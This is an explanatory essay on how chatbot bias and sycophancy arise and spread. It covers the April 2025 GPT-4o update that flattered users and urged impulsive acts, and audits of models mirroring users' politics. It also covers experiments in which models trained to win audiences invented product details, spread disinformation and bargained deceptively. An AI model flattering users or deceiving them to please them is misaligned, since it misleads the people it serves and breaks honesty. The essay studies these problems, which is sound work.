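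In the last stage of training, human raters rank several answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a reward model on these rankings, then tunes the chatbot to score well on it. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the chatbot learns to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". Sycophancy can develop without any rater wanting a chatbot that flatters, if raters choose the more pleasant answer thousands of times. Timoneda notes that, past a certain point, tuning a model to please raters makes its answers worse by the standard the ratings were meant to measure.

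Companies then add system prompts and filters, and they disclose only part of the process. Timoneda writes that, as a result, an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. In Alali's audit, answers from the Chinese company DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government, while answers from the other models mostly opposed it. DeepSeek's slant is an accident if the model absorbed it from its training text, but not if the company trained the model to take those positions, and the answers alone do not show which happened.

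### What the audits of 2026 measured

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that slant can depend on word choice. They tested seven open-weight models and three closed ones, available only through the developer's service, on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote two versions of each question, differing only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones.

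Full reversals were the extreme cases. Across all ten models, the two wordings produced answers an average of 0.74 points apart on a five-point scale. The gap grew to 1.14 points when the question included a politically loaded premise, such as that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy grow. The premise result is harder to interpret, because a model may be responding to the new claim rather than changing its position on the policy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that even the contested terms are not exact synonyms. Still, someone who merely uses their own side's vocabulary may get a partisan answer without asking for one.

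A model's answers also depend on what it is told about the user. The researchers placed short user biographies before the survey questions, using 2,700 combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education. Describing the user as liberal or conservative moved answers towards that side in every model with enough data to test, and had a much larger effect than any demographic detail.

Timoneda looked for the same behaviour under conditions closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position that matched the user's politics, whatever they were. Google's Gemma refused to answer almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users, without agreeing with them, and almost nobody else. xAI's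 Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. An earlier version, Grok 3, had also accommodated liberals on abortion, and Timoneda argues that a single score for average bias would have missed the change.

A model can also show a slant by answering requests about one side more fully than the other. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models the same request about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique that kept separating the religion from its extremists. An AI judge scored how evenly each model framed such pairs, with 100% meaning no detectable difference. Every leading model scored below 50%, from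 47.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 25.2% for Grok 4.3.

Each of the two GPT-5.5 answers might look reasonable by itself, and the lean appears only when someone compares them. A user normally sees only one, so a developer cannot count on complaints to reveal the problem. Tests can also mislead. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, found that reversing the meaning of their questionnaire items shifted most models' answers in unexpected directions, perhaps because the training data included similar questionnaires. Instead of a questionnaire, *IssueBench* (2025) uses 2.49 million writing requests on 212 issues, built from templates found in real conversations.

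### What slanted answers do to people

Writing assistants are a good place to look for the effects because users aren't asking for anyone's opinion. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text.

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest used a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A table in the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that beliefs changed by 13 points and that fewer than 30% of participants detected the bias. In the original paper, 45% of those with the favourable assistant later called social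 media good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side, though less than those who hurried. They were therefore not simply accepting suggestions to finish sooner. Only 10% noticed the imbalance when the assistant's slant matched their view, compared with 30% when it did not. The people who already agree with a slant are thus less likely to notice it, and they also have less reason to complain about it.

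The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant. In a sample they checked, 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the assigned side. The experiment shows what a heavily slanted assistant can do, but it gives little evidence of how often a model becomes that slanted by accident.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) tested the idea again in two experiments with 2,582 people, using several other issues. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The same suggestions had less effect when people only read them as plain text, so part of the influence seems to come from working them into one's own writing. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

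Warnings did work in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In this experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT told to change their minds. The strongest warning said that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and showed OpenAI's chief executive beside one of that party's politicians. It cut the chatbot's influence by 28%, and people who saw it argued back more. Warnings may have worked here because people had an opponent to argue with, which someone accepting the end of a half-written sentence does not. But the chatbot was defending the consensus among economists, so people who distrusted it kept more of their mistaken beliefs.

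None of these experiments used a slant that arose by itself. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, came closer. They had 1,912 Americans read either Wikipedia's account or a GPT-4o summary of two events, the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. They had asked the model to write as a historian and teacher, with no political instruction, and the summaries were factually accurate.

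Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale where 5 is extremely liberal, the GPT-4o group averaged 3.57 and the Wikipedia group 3.47. When the researchers asked for a liberal framing, the average was 3.67, so the default summaries moved readers about half as far as the liberal ones.

A tenth of a point is small, and the difference was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The experiment also covered only two events, although Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wider range of similar events in a liberal way. Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* but says they could compound for people who often consult chatbots. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only a single sitting.

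### No agreed neutral answer

GPT-4o's summaries had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, but they may not have been more liberal than a fair account would be. A reader who thinks Wikipedia leans right could conclude that GPT-4o corrected it, while a reader who thinks it leans left could conclude that GPT-4o's slant was larger than the comparison suggests. Checking facts would not settle the disagreement, since both accounts were accurate and differed in emphasis.

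Other audits face the same difficulty. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their baseline questions from national election surveys, which they call the closest available approximation to neutral wording. Phan and colleagues avoid the need for a neutral answer by defining bias as inconsistency. By this definition, someone who says "I hate cats" is not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. Likewise, a model that is harsh about a politician is not biased if it is equally harsh about that politician's counterpart.

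Consistency is a useful test, but it depends on the paired subjects being comparable. If Obama and Reagan deserve different amounts of criticism, a fair writer will treat them differently, and whether they deserve different amounts is the political question the test was supposed to avoid. A chatbot that gave climate science and climate denial the same respect would be consistent but would mislead its users. Refusing to answer is not always neutral either, because a model that refuses more often with some users than with others, as Claude did on abortion, treats them unequally.

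The developer's own account of what it wants is a better baseline for deciding what is an accident. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. By this standard, slanted answers aren't necessarily accidental. A company that sets out to build a conservative chatbot and gets a moderate one has had an accident, even if the answers are balanced, but there is no accident if it gets the slanted answers it wanted.

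This baseline has gaps too, because no published document could specify how to describe every strike in history. "Did not intend" can mean that an answer goes against the company's wishes, or only that nobody there ever thought about it. Most slanted answers, probably including GPT-4o's account of the Seattle strike, are unintended only in the second sense. But in that sense nearly everything a chatbot writes is unintended in its details, so calling an answer an accident depends mainly on showing that it did harm. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, calls the bias in GPT-4o's summaries unintentional and counts their influence on opinion as indirect harm to communities. Someone who thinks Americans should be more sympathetic to strikes may see no harm except that readers changed their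 views without knowing what had influenced them.

A developer may also intend one effect of a change and not another. Shu and colleagues give the example of Grok, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. xAI wanted a less restrained chatbot, but that does not mean it wanted those posts. *Playing with the dials of belief* gives a milder, hypothetical example, in which a company makes its assistant more hopeful in political conversations. If earlier training had treated anger about policing as abusive more often than anger about taxes, the new setting would mute complaints about policing more than complaints about taxes. This political slant would be an accident, even though the same setting produced the optimism the company intended.

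### When a known slant stops being an accident

A developer can learn more about a model's answers while the answers themselves stay the same. Suppose a chatbot describes strikes more favourably than its developer's published guidelines call for, and at first nobody notices. Any harm is then an accident, because the slant goes against what the developer says it wants. Whether the developer should have looked harder is a separate question about blame.

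Then an outside researcher measures the slant and publishes the result. The company has to check the finding, since audits can be wrong, and work out a correction that does not create a new problem. Harm that occurs in the meantime can still reasonably be called accidental, because nobody decided to accept it and correcting a model takes time.

A year later, the company has confirmed the slant but left it in place through two new releases, because correcting it would take staff away from other work. The company does not want the slant, so in a strict sense it is still unintended, just as a driver does not intend to wear down the road. But "accident" is a strange word for something the company expected, could have prevented and chose to continue.

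The slant stops being an accident when a company knows about it, could correct it with reasonable effort and releases the model anyway. The definition of accident should therefore exclude behaviour that the makers and operators knowingly accept, as well as behaviour they intend. The effort required matters because some slants may be very hard to remove. Phan and colleagues show that at least some correction is possible. They trained a small open-weight model on roughly a thousand prompts, rewarding balanced and helpful answers, and its score for even framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. Its helpfulness score also rose, so the model had not become more even by refusing to engage. The training may not work as well on a much larger commercial model, but a company that had not tried it would have little basis for saying that the slant could not be corrected.

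When a company knowingly leaves a slant in place, the harm has a clear cause and a responsible company, but it is hard to place in any of the three categories. It is no longer an accident. It is not misuse either, unless tolerating a fault counts as an unethical purpose. It is also not structural by the one-agent test, because the company could fix it alone.

Finally, the company discovers that many customers like the slant and starts advertising an assistant that takes the workers' side. The assistant describes any given strike exactly as it did before, but the slant is now intended, so it cannot be an accident. It may not be misuse either. Unlike the bookshop's customers, people who choose a pro-worker assistant know roughly what they are getting, as readers of a partisan newspaper do, so the company deceives its users less than it did before.

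A company might also study a reported slant and decide that its chatbot's account is right and the auditor's baseline is wrong. If the company then keeps the account, "accident" no longer applies, because the company has adopted that account as its own position. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from neglect unless the company published its reasons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, then discovered that the update had given the model an unwanted disposition and withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

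OpenAI had made several changes at once, including an extra reward in training based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes press thumbs-up for an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the model even more sycophantic. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may have made the effect worse in some cases.

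OpenAI had some warning. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but no test before release measured it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more worried about its tone. The standard tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it based on that trial and later called the decision "the wrong call".

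By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

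The accident label fits this case better than it fits most political slants, because the model's behaviour can be compared with a stated intention. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The case also passes the one-agent test, since OpenAI could have prevented the harm by paying more attention to its testers. At release, the company knew that this kind of fault was possible and had hints of it in this model, but it had no measurement to weigh against the favourable user trial. Once it had clear evidence, it acted within days and never knowingly left the fault in place.

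Part of what happened was deliberate, though. OpenAI wanted a model that users liked more, rewarded it for being liked and released it because users liked it. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system's reliability as how far it functions "as intended by the developer or user". A chatbot that agreed with people who enjoyed agreement was arguably working as its users intended. It failed only against OpenAI's broader aim that it be honest and useful over a longer period. The accident was that the model did too well at something the company had rewarded.

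OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat faults of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to testers' judgements. It also said that users would be able to choose among several default personalities. This last promise could make it harder to distinguish faults from intended features. OpenAI did not propose to offer flattery, but a company that lets users choose a warmer and more agreeable chatbot may end up offering as an option the same behaviour it once produced by accident.

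### Sycophancy in later models

Later models still adjust their answers to suit the user. In Timoneda's audit, all six systems accommodated the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question Timoneda included because nothing was at stake. Bianchi and colleagues gave models a few sample answers with a political lean and found that newer leading models followed the lean more reliably than small or older ones. Timoneda also cites Nogueira and colleagues (2026), who found two to three times as much sycophancy when a user argued over several turns as when the user asked a direct question. These audits measured agreement on opinions, so they do not show whether later models still encourage anger and impulsive acts, as OpenAI said an earlier one did.

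Developers have some control over this tendency. Of the six systems that agreed with users about pizza, five gave the same answers on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking. Timoneda concludes that models can hold back from agreeing, and that whether they do is a matter of policy. This makes it harder to attribute GPT's mirroring of users on abortion to training that nobody could have steered. OpenAI may have chosen that behaviour, overlooked it, or noticed it and left it alone.

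## Structural harm from many uses that are harmless one at a time

When programmers ask chatbots instead of posting on a forum, each one gets a quick and usually correct answer and does nobody any noticeable harm. Over time, though, everyone loses a public record of questions and answers, and AI companies lose material for training their chatbots. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o because it controlled the model, but no company has that kind of control over where programmers ask their questions.

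Harm that adds up in this way is the best reason to have a structural category. Discussions often merge it with the idea that commercial and political pressures lead people to build or use AI badly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe kept the two apart, asking separately how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI. For belief, the first question is how AI changes the surroundings in which people form beliefs, and the second is how existing incentives change what AI tells them.

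*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how courts, banks, newsrooms and election officials rely on evidence that used to be hard to forge, such as a familiar voice or a convincing document. Now that AI makes forgery easy, everyone has to do more checking, including people who never encounter a fake, a burden Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax". In Hong Kong in early 2024, for example, an employee authorised large transfers after a video meeting with fabricated versions of senior colleagues. The fraud was misuse, but no single fraudster is responsible for the checks that other firms must now make on genuine calls. Ferrara illustrates the tax with cases like this one but does not measure it.

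AI can also change how people get information without producing any fakes. A search engine returns a list of documents and leaves the reader to compare them, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) use the word "epistemia" for a situation in which people accept an answer because it sounds plausible, without evaluating it. They too offer an argument rather than data. Part of it depends on the disputed claim that language models form no beliefs or models of the world, but the concern about readers does not.

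### A perspective or a category

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Sam Clarke with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk. The analyst asks which incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. Accidents and misuse can both have such causes, so on this view it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, but not what proportion of AI risk is structural.

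The post gives two examples of mass misinformation. In one, incentives shape AI, because researchers release language models to earn the career rewards of publication, and other people then use the models to produce falsehoods. In the other, AI changes its surroundings. Language models make misinformation cheaper, which encourages more of it, until people trust online information less and societies struggle to coordinate in a crisis. Both examples overlap with misuse because somebody lies on purpose. This overlap makes it hard to count harms by category, but people looking for places to intervene can still consider publication norms and the cost of producing falsehoods, as well as the people who lie.

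Other writers use "structural" as a category anyway. David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". In a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke later considered a compromise, calling a harm structural if it is mostly due to incentives, but objected that nobody knows what "mostly" means.

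Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, makes the most thorough attempt to define the category, describing structural risks as the dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within wider social and technical systems, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Kilian divides these risks into three classes. In the first, an existing social structure leads to the danger, as when a norm of open publication spreads unsafe models. In the second, an AI system alters society, as Kilian thinks social media algorithms did. The third consists of feedback loops, such as a race between companies that leads governments to invest, which speeds up the race.

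The first two classes match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions, and the feedback loops are a useful addition. Distrust of online information might encourage propagandists, whose work would then deepen the distrust. But it is hard to decide which class a risk belongs in. Under social causes, Kilian discusses AI narrowing the range of human decisions, because businesses have incentives to adopt AI, but the narrowing itself is an effect of AI. Kilian also writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, calls the ordering of causes "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and concedes that structural risk "can be framed more clearly as a perspective".

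If structural risk includes most AI risks, the category is too broad to help sort them. The one-agent test narrows it by excluding any harm that a single agent could have made much less likely, even if many incentives contributed to that harm. Whether the narrower category contains anything interesting depends on whether harmless individual choices can add up to a harm that no individual could prevent.

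### A thousand voters and one model

Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question of fact, and each is independently right 60% of the time. On average, about 601 of them vote correctly, which is 100 more than a majority needs. The standard deviation, a measure of how far chance typically moves the total, is √(1,001 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15.5 votes. For the majority to be wrong, the total would have to fall about 6.5 standard deviations below average, which has a chance of less than one in ten billion. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

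Now let *c* of these people copy the answer of a single model that is right 90% of the time. Each copier does much better than before. However, the copiers are now all right together or all wrong together. When the model is wrong, the only correct votes come from the other 1,001 − *c* people, of whom about 60% are right. On average they fall short of a majority when

0.6 × (1,001 − *c*) < 500.5, which means *c* > 166.8.

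That is one person in six. When the model is right, the majority is almost certainly right too. The majority's accuracy is therefore about 0.9 + 0.1*q*, where *q* is the chance that the other voters outvote the copiers when the model is wrong.

| People who copy | Average accuracy of one person | Chance of a correct majority when the model is wrong (*q*) | Overall accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
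| 0 | 60.0% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 167 | 65.0% | 50% | 95.0% |
| 200 | 66.0% | 8% | 90.8% |
| 250 | 67.5% | 0.01% | 90.0% |
| 1,001 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0% |

When just over one in six people copy the model and it is wrong, the majority is about as likely to be wrong as right. When one in four copy it, the majority is wrong almost every time the model is. As more people copy the model, the average person's accuracy keeps rising, while the group's accuracy falls or stays at 90%. If there are 400 copiers, one who went back to independent judgement would be right less often and wouldn't noticeably change the group's result. As far as the users are concerned, the harm is therefore structural by the one-agent test.

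The example assumes that copiers never check the model, that it gives everyone the same answer, and that the other voters neither consult the copiers nor share any source of error. The last assumption exaggerates the loss most. Real people read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks, so they share some errors, and a real majority is far from certain to be right even before anyone copies the model. Copying therefore lowers its accuracy by less than the example suggests.

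Copying the model does harm only where people had useful independent judgement to pool. Where they didn't, copying can make the majority more accurate. If a common misconception meant that each person was right only 45% of the time, the majority would be right less than 0.1% of the time. With 200 people copying the model, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

People rarely vote on facts, but they do pool judgements, as juries and scientific reviewers do. Someone who hears the same answer from five friends may take this as strong confirmation, but if all five asked the same chatbot, their answers amount to one piece of evidence.

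### Whether different models make different mistakes

People use different models, which could protect them. Suppose 600 of the 1,001 voters copy, with 200 using each of three models that are each right 90% of the time. If the models err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If the models always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as with one model.

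Real models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42% against an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

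Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because a well-written question has one especially tempting wrong answer, so people who got these questions wrong might also have agreed more than a third of the time. Even so, a voter cares less about why two models share an error than about whether consulting both would reveal it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested a similar safeguard, in which two models judge the same claims. Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

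Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to test the effects of correlated judgement. Twenty firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people randomly, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Some of this exclusion may be deserved, since even careful and independent recruiters would agree about the weakest applicants. But if the models underrate an applicant for the same bad reason, the next firm may well make the same mistake.

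### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Many requests to chatbots have no single correct answer, and the concern with these is that everyone will get the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, repeating each request 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the answers were, with 1 as the closest match. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

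Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang's team compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer's team instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

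They also dispute the study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. They quote a version of the paper in which the answers "form just two primary clusters", rivers and weavers. The wording in another version is more cautious, describing two prominent regions in a plot. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the answers by content, they found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers in their own sample of 15 newer models and in 90.2% of the original answers they could obtain. This undermines the claim of two clusters but hardly suggests variety. However, of the twelve topics they tried, time was among those with the least varied answers.

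Neither team measured how much people's answers vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a crowd of human writers might do so nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who compared people and models on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

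A deployer may be able to reduce the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. In the strongest versions, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A deployer could add such wording to its system prompt, so users would not have to change their own prompts.

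Repetition of this kind harms knowledge only indirectly. A thousand people can all compare time to a river without coming to believe anything false. Harm to knowledge is more likely when people repeat the same argument or standard of judgement, because they then lose alternatives that might have corrected them.

### What people write with the same assistants

Several experiments have found the same pattern as in the voting example in people's own writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a large conference on human–computer interaction, summarises them. Doshi and Hauser found that a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a model trained to follow instructions made different authors' essays less diverse. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming, though each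 user felt more productive.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the content of people's arguments changes too. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly allowed 55 of them to use GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to take no side. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, so the model may not have caused all of the extra neutrality.

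A second test in the same study avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, together with experts' comments and the students' own revisions. They had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, whichever company had made the model. The resulting style and content were unlike those of any of the students' essays. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and a model asked to fix the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

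Shared assistants may also affect how experts judge each other's work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. An earlier analysis had found that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the conference's reviews. The AI reviews scored papers a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. One reviewer with unusual standards has little effect on a conference, but if a fifth of reviewers borrow the same standards, authors may start writing to meet them. The researchers also cite Hao and colleagues (2024), who found that scientists using AI published more and were cited more, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics.

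At least one study of writing, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), found no clear break when chatbots arrived. It tested how well a classifier could identify authors' native languages from their academic English. The classifier's score fell by 10 to 12 percentage points from the period before neural machine translation spread, around 2016, to the period after large language models were released. Most of that decline came before language models, and the later drop was not statistically significant. Papers by Chinese authors remained as easy to identify or became easier. Academic English was already growing more uniform before chatbots, so anyone who simply compares writing from before and after ChatGPT will attribute some changes to chatbots that they did not cause.

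### The decline of public questions

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public, is the clearest case of a shared source in decline. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that the site received 78% fewer questions in July 2026 than a year earlier, and 99.3% fewer than at its peak in March 2014. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead usually saves time, but the answer stays in a private conversation, where nobody else can find it, correct it or point out that it no longer works.

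Chatbots cannot explain the whole decline, because the number of questions began to fall long before generative AI, as Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. The evidence for chatbots' effect is better for the period just after ChatGPT appeared. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that found a 25% drop in activity within six months, with the largest falls in posts about the most popular programming languages. It also cites findings that newer users left while experienced ones stayed, and that the remaining questions were more complex and better documented.

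The loss of knowledge may therefore be less than the archive's smaller size suggests. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. Questions that combined technical topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, about 1,672 more a month. If chatbots take over the repetitive questions and people concentrate on new ones, the public record could even improve. But the data end in 2023, and in July 2026 the site received 1,442 questions of all kinds, fewer than that monthly increase.

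Sharma also sees a problem for the models, which need human data to improve: "they're thinning the source that created them". If this is right, users could get worse answers about new software, which the old archive doesn't cover. That would be one of Kilian's feedback loops. None of these sources measures whether it has begun, and model developers may find other data to replace the forum's.

No single programmer could reverse the decline by posting again, but OpenAI might have slowed it considerably by withdrawing ChatGPT in the first weeks after its release. By 2026, programmers who lost access to one company's chatbot could switch to another the same day. The harm became more structural as more companies entered the market, although each programmer's behavior stayed the same.

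### Models trained to win an audience

The competition that spreads responsibility across companies also influences what they train their models to do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train a model to win over an audience. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about contests in which everyone gives up something they value to keep up.

The researchers used two small open-weight models from the Qwen and Meta Llama families. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini commented on them and chose a favourite. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winning versions. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They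 used GPT-4o to check the results for falsehoods and other harmful content.

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. One trained model invented a silicone material for a watch case whose description mentioned none. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78. The paper's abstract pairs some gains in popularity with increases in deception from different runs, but the pattern also appears within single runs, such as these from the second variant:

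| Task and model | Win rate against its untrained version | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract gives the Qwen result on social media as a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which is correct but sounds larger than a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The last row is an exception because Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation, which shows that gaining an audience does not always require deceiving it.

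The simulated audience is a weakness, since real customers might notice an invented detail or punish the seller for it later. El and Zou checked one case with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that the false claims were the reason.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model to bargain, rewarding it only for its own gains. It became more deceptive, even though they did not reward deception directly. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a model's rate of deception rose by only 2 percentage points, not a statistically clear change, after training that rewarded it for serving a business's interests. That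 training lasted just 50 steps, which may have been too short to show an effect. In another test in the same paper, training that favoured honesty reduced how often the model lied.

These experiments support one part of the structural argument, that rewarding a model for success can make it less honest even when nobody wants that. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that more persuasive models were less accurate also suggests this. *Moloch's Bargain* does not test the other part, that competition forces companies to train their models this way. Each trained model competed against its own earlier version, and no honest seller went out of business or copied a dishonest rival. In the sales task, an honest seller would have lost about 56 contests in every 100, which gives it a reason to imitate the rival but hardly forces it to.

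The invented silicone case also differs from the copied vote, because a false claim about a product misleads the customer who reads it, whatever other sellers do. Copying a good model helps the copier and does damage only when other people copy it too. Incentives can thus cause harms that are quite ordinary taken one at a time. A seller who told the model to be truthful and did not know about the false claim has had an accident, and one who knew and carried on has tolerated a known fault. The structural perspective also explains why so many sellers would be training their models for sales at once. If one seller stops, its own customers are better off, but the overall amount of deception in a crowded market barely changes.

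### When one developer could fix it

One objection to the voting example is that its harm is not structural by the one-agent test. Changing one copier's behaviour does nothing, but one developer controls the model that all the copiers use. If that developer raised the model's accuracy from 90% to 99%, the majority's chance of being wrong would fall from 10% to 1%. The number of people who contribute to a harm is therefore a poor guide to whether it is structural if they all depend on one company.

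This is right about a specific error or slant. If a dominant chatbot misdescribes a law to 50 million people, its developer can correct the description for all of them, and the correction works because it gives users no reason to switch to a rival. The total harm is large, but it has a single source, so it belongs with accidents, or with misuse if someone intended it.

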